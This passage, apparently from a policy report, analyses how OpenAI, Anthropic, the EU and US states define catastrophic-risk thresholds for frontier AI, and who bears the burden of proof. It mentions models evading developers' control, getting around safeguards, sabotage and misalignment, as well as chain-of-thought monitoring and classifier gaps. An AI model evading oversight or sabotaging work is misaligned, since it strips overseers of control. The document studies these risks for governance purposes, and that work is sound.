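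The drift can return when OpenAI decides how strong the safeguards must be. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is fairly weak, because a company can be more protective than a careless rival and still have inadequate safeguards.

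Someone has to judge whether tests demonstrate the ability a threshold describes, even though the description looks more objective than a word like "tolerable". OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. Anthropic doesn't specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has reached a threshold, because it says AI is changing too quickly.

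Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at the two companies, which comparing the wording of the thresholds alone would not show. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deploying a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy made a similar promise to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since a redesign in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

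### A number for severity and none for likelihood

OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition helps determine which abilities get a threshold. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can measure the ability and identify a plausible path from it to harm on that scale. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools available in 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion didn't meet these criteria, so OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies. A gradual loss of public trust would probably not meet them either, however serious it became.

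OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 that explains how the company meets its legal duties, sets a much lower threshold. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the two documents' thresholds for deaths differ by a factor of about 40.

Anthropic gives no general figure for what counts as a catastrophe. It refers to existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". For new kinds of weapon, it has in mind events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic.

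OpenAI's framework describes likelihood only in words and includes no probability in its thresholds or its standard for safeguards. OpenAI justifies its High biological threshold by citing a "significantly increased likelihood" of attacks. It evaluates how likely severe harm would be once safeguards are in place, and deploys the model only if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In the companion document, OpenAI states that it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it describes the resulting tiers in terms of what a model can do.

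A numerical risk limit needs a frequency as well as a severity. HSE's limit for major industrial sites, which starts at fifty deaths, sets the frequency at 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 2,000 deaths would be 1 in 200,000 a year. OpenAI attaches no frequency to either of its thresholds. It could accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 as sufficiently minimised, or insist on 1 in ten million, and an outsider would have no basis for calling either decision a breach.

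OpenAI could publish the likelihood it is aiming for and use it to set the capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Outsiders could then at least argue about whether the thresholds were in the right place. OpenAI could reasonably answer that a probability would suggest more precision than anyone has, but it would not have to make each release depend on an estimate.

### What a test of ability leaves out

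Capability thresholds are attractive mainly because a developer can test for them with only the model and some good testers. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers before deployment, and can follow them with expert attempts at misuse or laboratory studies. To approximate what a determined attacker could do, it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and gives that version the best available tools. Because better tools keep appearing, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with the model.

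These tests show what a model could contribute to an attack. The risk also depends on how many people want to attack, how well society can defend itself and whether the developer's safeguards hold. In the epidemic example, ten times as many attackers meant ten times the risk from the same model. Safeguards can matter just as much. Two models may cross the same threshold even though one is offered through a service that blocks nine in ten attempts and the other can be downloaded by users, who can remove its safeguards. Developers therefore assess safeguards separately after a model crosses a threshold. Crossing it can prompt an investigation but isn't enough to determine how dangerous the release would be.

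A capability threshold can therefore trigger action over an ability that is harmless in practice. Suppose that, in the epidemic example, DNA suppliers begin screening all their orders, which cuts a capable novice's chance of completing the other steps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Even if the model enabled every novice to complete the laboratory work, the risk would now stay within the limit. But the old threshold of 10% would still require the developer to restrict the model, which might then refuse legitimate virologists' questions. This mistake is serious but not usually disastrous, and the developer can correct it by updating the risk model.

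The more dangerous failure happens when several modest abilities together pose a serious threat but none crosses a threshold. The ransomware attack in the previous section had nine steps and a 6.4% chance of success. If an AI system raised the chance of success at each step by a tenth, the whole attack's chance of success would rise to about 15%. A tester who looked at the steps one at a time would see only nine small improvements. If the system also let each gang make twice as many attempts, the expected loss would be nearly five times as high.

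Thresholds for whole operations, like OpenAI's for cyberattacks, catch some of these combinations, but others cut across categories. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber abilities that could also work alone for long periods might get around technical safeguards and compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Yet OpenAI treats long-range autonomy as a research subject and sets no threshold for it. Autonomy leads to an extra safeguards report only if the model has already reached High or Critical in a tracked category. A highly autonomous model just short of High in cybersecurity would trigger nothing automatically, though the Safety Advisory Group could still use its judgement.

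Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is better than one based on capability alone, because it also considers how much people rely on a system and what the system has access to. The same model can be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it when it helps to train its successor. But the threshold uses terms like "highly relied on" and "moderate capacity", which are harder to test for than a laboratory skill. Drafters will often face this trade-off, because a threshold that covers more of the real danger is harder to check with a standard test.

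Some of OpenAI's precautions in the summer of 2026 came from outside its threshold system. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the company's slowdown to evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical cyber threshold and to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research computing clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and concluded that it needed a broader approach than the current framework.

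By late September, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This requirement would apply whether or not a test had found a dangerous ability. Drafters can add similar triggers for incidents and stages of development, so that developers still have a duty to act if tests miss a dangerous ability.

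### Training compute as a first filter

The amount of computation used to train a model is an even less direct indicator of harm than the model's capabilities. It can serve as a proxy because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Koessler and colleagues call it "a very imperfect proxy" but value it because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before there is a model to test. EU lawmakers set the AI Act's threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and the US executive order, since rescinded, set it at 10²⁶.

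The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor basis for deciding whether to release it, because it doesn't show what the developer trained the model to do or how efficiently. Anthropic gives a hypothetical example of a typical year in which developers use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient. After two years of such efficiency gains, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using a ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is well below the EU's threshold.

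Developers can also add abilities after the main training run. OpenAI reported in 2025 that advances in reasoning could give models new abilities with less training than before. Its companion document explains that the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on the compute thresholds set in law. The framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, major new agents, and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones if their abilities jump unexpectedly.

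Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models for closer scrutiny and some early precautions, such as better security, and leave the decision about release to capability thresholds and risk limits. Missing a dangerous model at this stage is much worse than flagging a harmless one, because the dangerous model may get no testing at all, while the harmless one only goes through some unnecessary testing. A drafter should therefore set the compute threshold low, lower it as training becomes more efficient, and let the regulator require scrutiny of a smaller model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

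## Deciding when tests cannot show whether a threshold is crossed

A capability threshold works as intended only if testers can tell whether a model has crossed it, and by 2026 they often couldn't. When a model passes every test, the results show only the minimum it can do. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to base that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

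When a test is inconclusive, whether a developer must add safeguards depends on who has the burden of proof. If the rule requires safeguards only once someone shows that a model is dangerous, the developer can continue without them. It must add them if the rule requires safeguards until the developer shows that the model is safe. If the rule doesn't specify who must prove what, the developer can decide for itself when the result comes in.

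### Biology at Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards include tighter security and classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

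Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to the relevant models in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that they had crossed the threshold, and nine months later it still didn't know whether they had. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, since a model can answer questions about virology without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory. Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

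A laboratory trial should give better evidence than a quiz. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned each person to use either the internet or the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, the novices worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the core tasks. Only about 5% of the AI-assisted novices succeeded, a result that Parry and colleagues' forecasters had overestimated.

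The trial was too small to show that the models were below a threshold for "significant help". Each group had about 76 people, so a 5% success rate means roughly four people succeeded. If AI doubled that rate to 10%, a trial of this size would have at best a one in five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 430 people per group, or about 860 novices spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

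The result is also weak evidence about newer models. Anthropic had the same problem with a laboratory trial that it supported, because more powerful models were available by the time the study ended. A finding that a model is dangerous probably applies to its successors too, but a finding that a model is harmless becomes less reliable once the next model is released. Because trials take this long, a developer that waits for one to show danger will tend to act at least one model generation late, and a developer that needs one to show safety may never get a result in time.

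Anthropic acted without waiting for the doubt to be resolved, and it considers the burden of doing so reasonable. A false alarm meant that classifiers blocked some legitimate questions, whereas a missed danger could have led to a weapon. But the precaution depended on the safeguards working. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of weapon, though not above "low".

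Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But it found that its uncertainty about whether it had crossed one made its case weak.

### Astra and the critical cyber threshold

OpenAI faced a similar doubt on a much shorter timescale. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The test results had come in over the previous few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before.

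OpenAI then tightened security around its more capable models, with isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for model files. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert a security team, which can interrupt risky activity. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra.

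OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level, but when a model might have reached that level, OpenAI halted only the work that didn't meet its new controls. This was sensible, since controlled experiments carry less risk than uncontrolled ones. However, OpenAI wrote the controls and decided which activities met them, so outsiders couldn't tell how much work had stopped.

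Cyber tests can give quicker answers than biology tests because they more closely resemble real attacks. A model that writes a working exploit for a real program has already done part of an attacker's job. But the Critical threshold refers to many well-protected critical systems, and testers cannot responsibly have a model attack a working power grid. They have to use substitutes and infer how the model would perform on the real systems, so even good tests are likely to leave some doubt about whether it has crossed that threshold.

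OpenAI had also acted early. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described the safeguards it was preparing. A drafter could make this practice a duty by adding a clause, so that the trigger applies when a model has reached the threshold "or the developer cannot rule out that it has". The clause will cover more models as they get better at the tests, which is a reason to attach it to safeguards that a developer could accept permanently.

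### Twice the pace of AI progress

A numerical threshold may not remove the ambiguity. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, whether observed or expected.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains what doubling the rate of progress means. If developers use three times as much computation in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined effect is the same as using 3 × 3, or 9, times as much computation. Doubling the rate fits two normal years of progress into one. Because growth compounds, that year's progress is equivalent to using 9 × 9, or 81, times as much computation, not 18 times.

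If computation still only triples, better methods have to provide the remaining factor of 27, which would normally take three years. Methods must therefore improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

Researchers have to speed up even more than that because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finding better methods takes computation for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in discovery, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, raises the figure to about ten, very uncertainly, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when everyone works faster. By the same model, if all of a company's researchers worked three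 times as fast, progress would speed up by a factor of only about 1.4. Staff could therefore feel that AI had transformed their work while the company was still well below the threshold.

Anthropic has repeatedly had to clarify what it is measuring. In April 2026 it specified that it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it addressed a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools but held steady with them. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, but nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of AI improving itself at an increasing rate. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

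In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw a private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording suggested a much clearer answer than Anthropic had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

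METR's staff also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They compared progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| How METR measured it | Pace compared with the earlier period |
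|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that would put AI's own contribution at 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, for a pace of 1.72 times the old one. Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The same data would give a different answer under a stricter threshold that required AI to double the pace by itself.

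Whether a threshold is crossed also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of four measures of AI capability had already sped up relative to the trend since 2023. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, seem to have caused this. If they made progress 1.5 times as fast, for example, a further 1.9-fold increase would bring it to 2.85 times the older rate. Anthropic's rule uses the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI as its baseline, which makes the threshold harder to reach and adds another date that people can dispute.

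Outsiders also had less data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's documents for earlier model releases put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and later at about 1.7. The estimate rose to 1.9 after METR included recent models that Anthropic was using only internally. Even then, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Although the threshold is numerical, the public still can't check whether Anthropic has reached it.

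In early November, Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic announced in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

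Measurement could not settle whether the threshold had been crossed, but the words "or expect" let Anthropic act before the evidence was complete, without deciding whether 1.9 was close enough to two. But an expectation is even harder to check than a measurement, so a less candid company with the same data could have claimed to expect something else.

Meeting the threshold also had fairly mild consequences. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of any Risk Report covering a model that meets it, if redactions would keep readers of the public version from judging the report's conclusions. The policy doesn't automatically require a pause. A company will more readily admit that it has crossed a threshold if this leads to an unwelcome review than if it has to stop work.

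### From safety levels to arguments

Anthropic's earlier policy had stricter consequences. One of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

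When Anthropic launched the earlier Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The duty to report then depended on comparing the models' capabilities, which Anthropic could do fairly easily.

Two weeks later Anthropic redesigned the whole policy. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but stopped setting fixed lists of safeguards for future capability levels, an approach it had come to consider "overly rigid". Instead, it described what a developer should be able to argue at each threshold. For known kinds of weapon, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. For automated research, the argument also has to cover malicious insiders,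 including the chief executive. The argument that a model won't commit sabotage can at first be simple and rest on what the model can't do. As models improve, a developer will probably need to add monitoring, code review and evidence that its models don't deceive people.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change besides the ambiguity of its thresholds. It said that one company may be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable states is not currently possible. It also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. GovAI adds that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced a pause, and that this problem applies to any threshold with burdensome consequences.

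The new approach closely resembles a British tolerability judgement. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the absolute risk remaining after safeguards. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, which the Seoul commitments never required. This approach lets a developer consider all the evidence rather than treat a single test as decisive.

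But the demand for a strong argument is a limit set in words. A developer meets it by showing that catastrophe won't become "significantly more likely", even if it hasn't adopted a cheap and useful safeguard, which ALARP would require. The judgement about benefits is closer to the British model, except that Anthropic judges its own products. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough, whereas in Britain an outside regulator can reject a nuclear operator's safety case.

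Anthropic commits to the strong argument only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. It also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and that outside bodies should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

GovAI objected most to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, which it thinks makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it required a sacrifice. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release won't get the same reaction. GovAI also worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

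However, the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely, and it ended up more positive about the redesign than it began because it preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. GovAI seems right about honesty, since the new policy makes it easier for Anthropic to report a high risk, but such a finding no longer commits the company to much.

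### Outside reviews of Anthropic's arguments

Requiring strong arguments only works if somebody can reject weak ones. METR's 2026 reviews are the best evidence so far of how strong Anthropic's arguments are.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey on the use of the model. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the original evidence alone. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

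*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" six months earlier. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

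This review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions.

Both times, METR thought that Anthropic was probably right but had not shown it. How much this matters depends on the burden of proof. A developer that has to act only when somebody demonstrates danger can carry on, since the reviewers think the risk is low, but one that has to make a strong argument first has failed, even if the reviewers agree with its conclusion. Neither review had the power to stop anything, so the burden of proof did not affect whether Anthropic could proceed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* makes a related complaint about the August report, that Anthropic essentially concedes several objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

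An argument that rests on a model's limitations also becomes weaker with each new model, whereas one that rests on safeguards might still hold as models become more capable. A drafter could ask reviewers to judge separately whether the risk is low and whether the developer's evidence shows that it is, and allow release only if both answers are yes. Otherwise a developer can pass for years because of what its reviewers already know, without learning to make the case itself.

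### Who has to prove what

METR's estimate shows how much the burden of proof can matter. The threshold is a factor of 2, the best estimate is 1.9, and the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

| Rule | Test a drafter might write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Act if danger is shown | The bottom of the interval is above 2 | 1.5 is too low, so no action |
| Act unless safety is shown | The top of the interval is not below 2 | 2.8 is above 2, so act |
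| Act inside a margin | The best estimate is at least 1.5 | 1.9 is above 1.5, so act |

The same applies to the other cases. If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger in biology, it would still have been waiting when it redesigned its policy in February 2026. By the same standard, OpenAI would have had no reason to tighten its controls on 7 August.

Requiring proof of danger also rewards poor testing. A small, noisy study gives a wide uncertainty interval, which makes it harder to show that a model is over the threshold. Requiring proof of safety reverses the incentive, since a developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards has to run better tests. The drawback is false alarms. Once models pass every available test for dangerous capabilities, the rule applies to all of them and no longer helps decide which model needs the most attention.

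A margin is a compromise in which the developer acts when a model gets close to the threshold, without having to settle exactly where the model stands. In the example, a margin starting at 1.5 would have triggered action in late September, when Anthropic published its estimate of at least 1.5, about six weeks before it declared that it had met the threshold. But someone has to choose how wide the margin is, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would still have fallen outside it.

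Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic dropped this requirement in 2024. It hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and it had found that it couldn't use its methods to predict confidently how a larger model would perform.

A fixed margin also lasts less time as progress speeds up. At the footnote's normal rate of 9 times a year, developers would use up a sixfold margin in about ten months. At the doubled rate of 81 times a year, it would last about five months, less than the six months Anthropic allows between Risk Reports. A drafter should therefore set the margin in months, using the latest rate of progress, and check that it is longer than the time needed to test a model and put the safeguards in place.

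The right burden of proof also depends on what action the threshold triggers. Classifiers block some harmless questions, but that is a minor drawback if they protect against an epidemic, so it makes sense to require them unless the developer can show that the model is safe. Stopping all development on the same evidence would be a much larger sacrifice, and a developer facing that prospect has a strong incentive to interpret its tests as reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted despite uncertainty when the sacrifice was manageable. This is weak evidence that either would halt a profitable release because it couldn't rule out that a threshold had been crossed.

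A rule could require less disruptive precautions first and set a deadline for deciding on stronger ones. As soon as a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it would have to tighten security, monitor the model's use and bring in outside testers. It would then have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to satisfy an independent reviewer that the model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. If it failed, it would have to restrict or withdraw the model. Without the deadline, a developer could keep saying that it can't rule out a crossing and put off that decision indefinitely, with only the initial precautions in place.

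## What laws and standards require developers to define

Developers first set thresholds voluntarily, but laws in the EU and several US states now require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks. None of the main laws and standards sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Several contain numbers, but these determine which companies and harms a law covers, and developers still decide what probability of harm is acceptable.

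| Text | What it contains | Who sets the permitted level of risk | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable tiers of capability, plus a safety margin | The developer, in advance and with reasons | Voluntary, published in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | The developer, by judgement | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
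| California's SB 53 | A size of catastrophe: more than 50 people or $1 billion | The developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same size of catastrophe | The developer | Amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US NIST framework | "Risk tolerance" | The organisation | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | "Tolerable risk", based on society's values | Whoever applies the guide | Voluntary |
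| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Grades of risk | Left open | Guidance |

### Setting criteria under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act's definition, as quoted by the medical-device consultancy Emergo by UL, refers to significant effects on the EU market, public health, security or society as a whole, but gives no number of deaths or probability. In practice, the Act picks out these models by training computation. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations, which may change, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). A developer whose model qualifies must notify the European Commission. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it then has four weeks to confirm a safety framework, so the compute threshold only determines who must write criteria.

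Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to define tiers in their framework for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and describe model capabilities, though they may also include risk estimates. At least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached. Signatories must also explain how they will use the tiers and why this ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

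The overall risk is the hardest part to justify with capability tiers, because "Tier 2 in biology" can't be added to "Tier 1 in cybersecurity". If a developer had instead estimated four separate risks at 1 in 10,000 a year each, it could add them to get about 1 in 2,500.

Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". The Code does not require them to set a maximum probability to compare their estimates with.

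Signatories must leave a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin must allow for a model improving after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. The Code says the margin must be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

Measure 4.2 attaches a firm consequence. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it has to:

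- withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary
- add safeguards
- identify, analyse and judge the risks again

Like the Seoul commitments, the Code lets each company set its own fixed limit. It goes a little further because its preamble recognises that appropriate safeguards will often have to be at least state of the art, but it does not require companies to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

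CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the main benefit in developers fixing their criteria in advance, which it says stops them from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. A signatory could still loosen a criterion, but it would have to record how and why it changed its framework and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

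Two other provisions in the Code compare models with each other. Signatories can give outside evaluators less access to a model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which resembles the French "at least as good" rule. They are also exempt from the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but the exemption covers more capable models each time somebody releases a stronger one for download.

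The Code is voluntary, and its text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act. Only formal EU standards can create a presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), although some commentators say the Code does too. The briefing adds that the Commission hasn't yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

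### "Judged to be acceptable"

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assists in robotic surgery (European Commission, *AI Act*). Article 9 requires the developer to reduce risk until what remains, both from each hazard and overall, is "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the developer makes the first judgement and an authority may later disagree.

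Article 9 also requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. As written, this is stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost. But a developer may argue that it can stop once the remaining risk is acceptable, and the article doesn't specify how the two requirements fit together.

The EU AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, which is the closest it comes to a numerical limit. For a hiring tool, the threshold could be a maximum gap in rejection rates between groups. The developer chooses the figure, which has to suit the system's purpose.

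The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly bought the EU time.

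The Act also bans nine practices outright, including social scoring. The newest ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images, took effect in December 2026.

### What the figures in California and New York do

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill from 2024 before signing SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

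These figures measure only severity. An earlier draft set the figure at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the figure is more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis. Neither version limited how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be.

The phrase "foreseeable and material" sets no numerical limit. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that its model will contribute to an attack killing 60 people. The developer has to decide for itself whether that chance is material. If it decides the chance is material, the risk counts as catastrophic and the developer has to manage it, but the definition doesn't forbid releasing the model.

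The earlier proposal for New York's RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This wording concerned which harms the developer would be responsible for and did not set a probability threshold. According to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that replaced the text with one that closely follows California's.

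The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework describing how it defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both before deploying a model. These clauses don't themselves prohibit deploying a model that exceeds a threshold, so such a prohibition exists only if the developer's own framework includes one.

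Several details of the New York text affect what counts:

- **One incident at a time.** The deaths must come from a single incident. Ten attacks that each killed 40 people would cause 400 deaths without any of them meeting the definition.
- **Three routes to harm.** The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.
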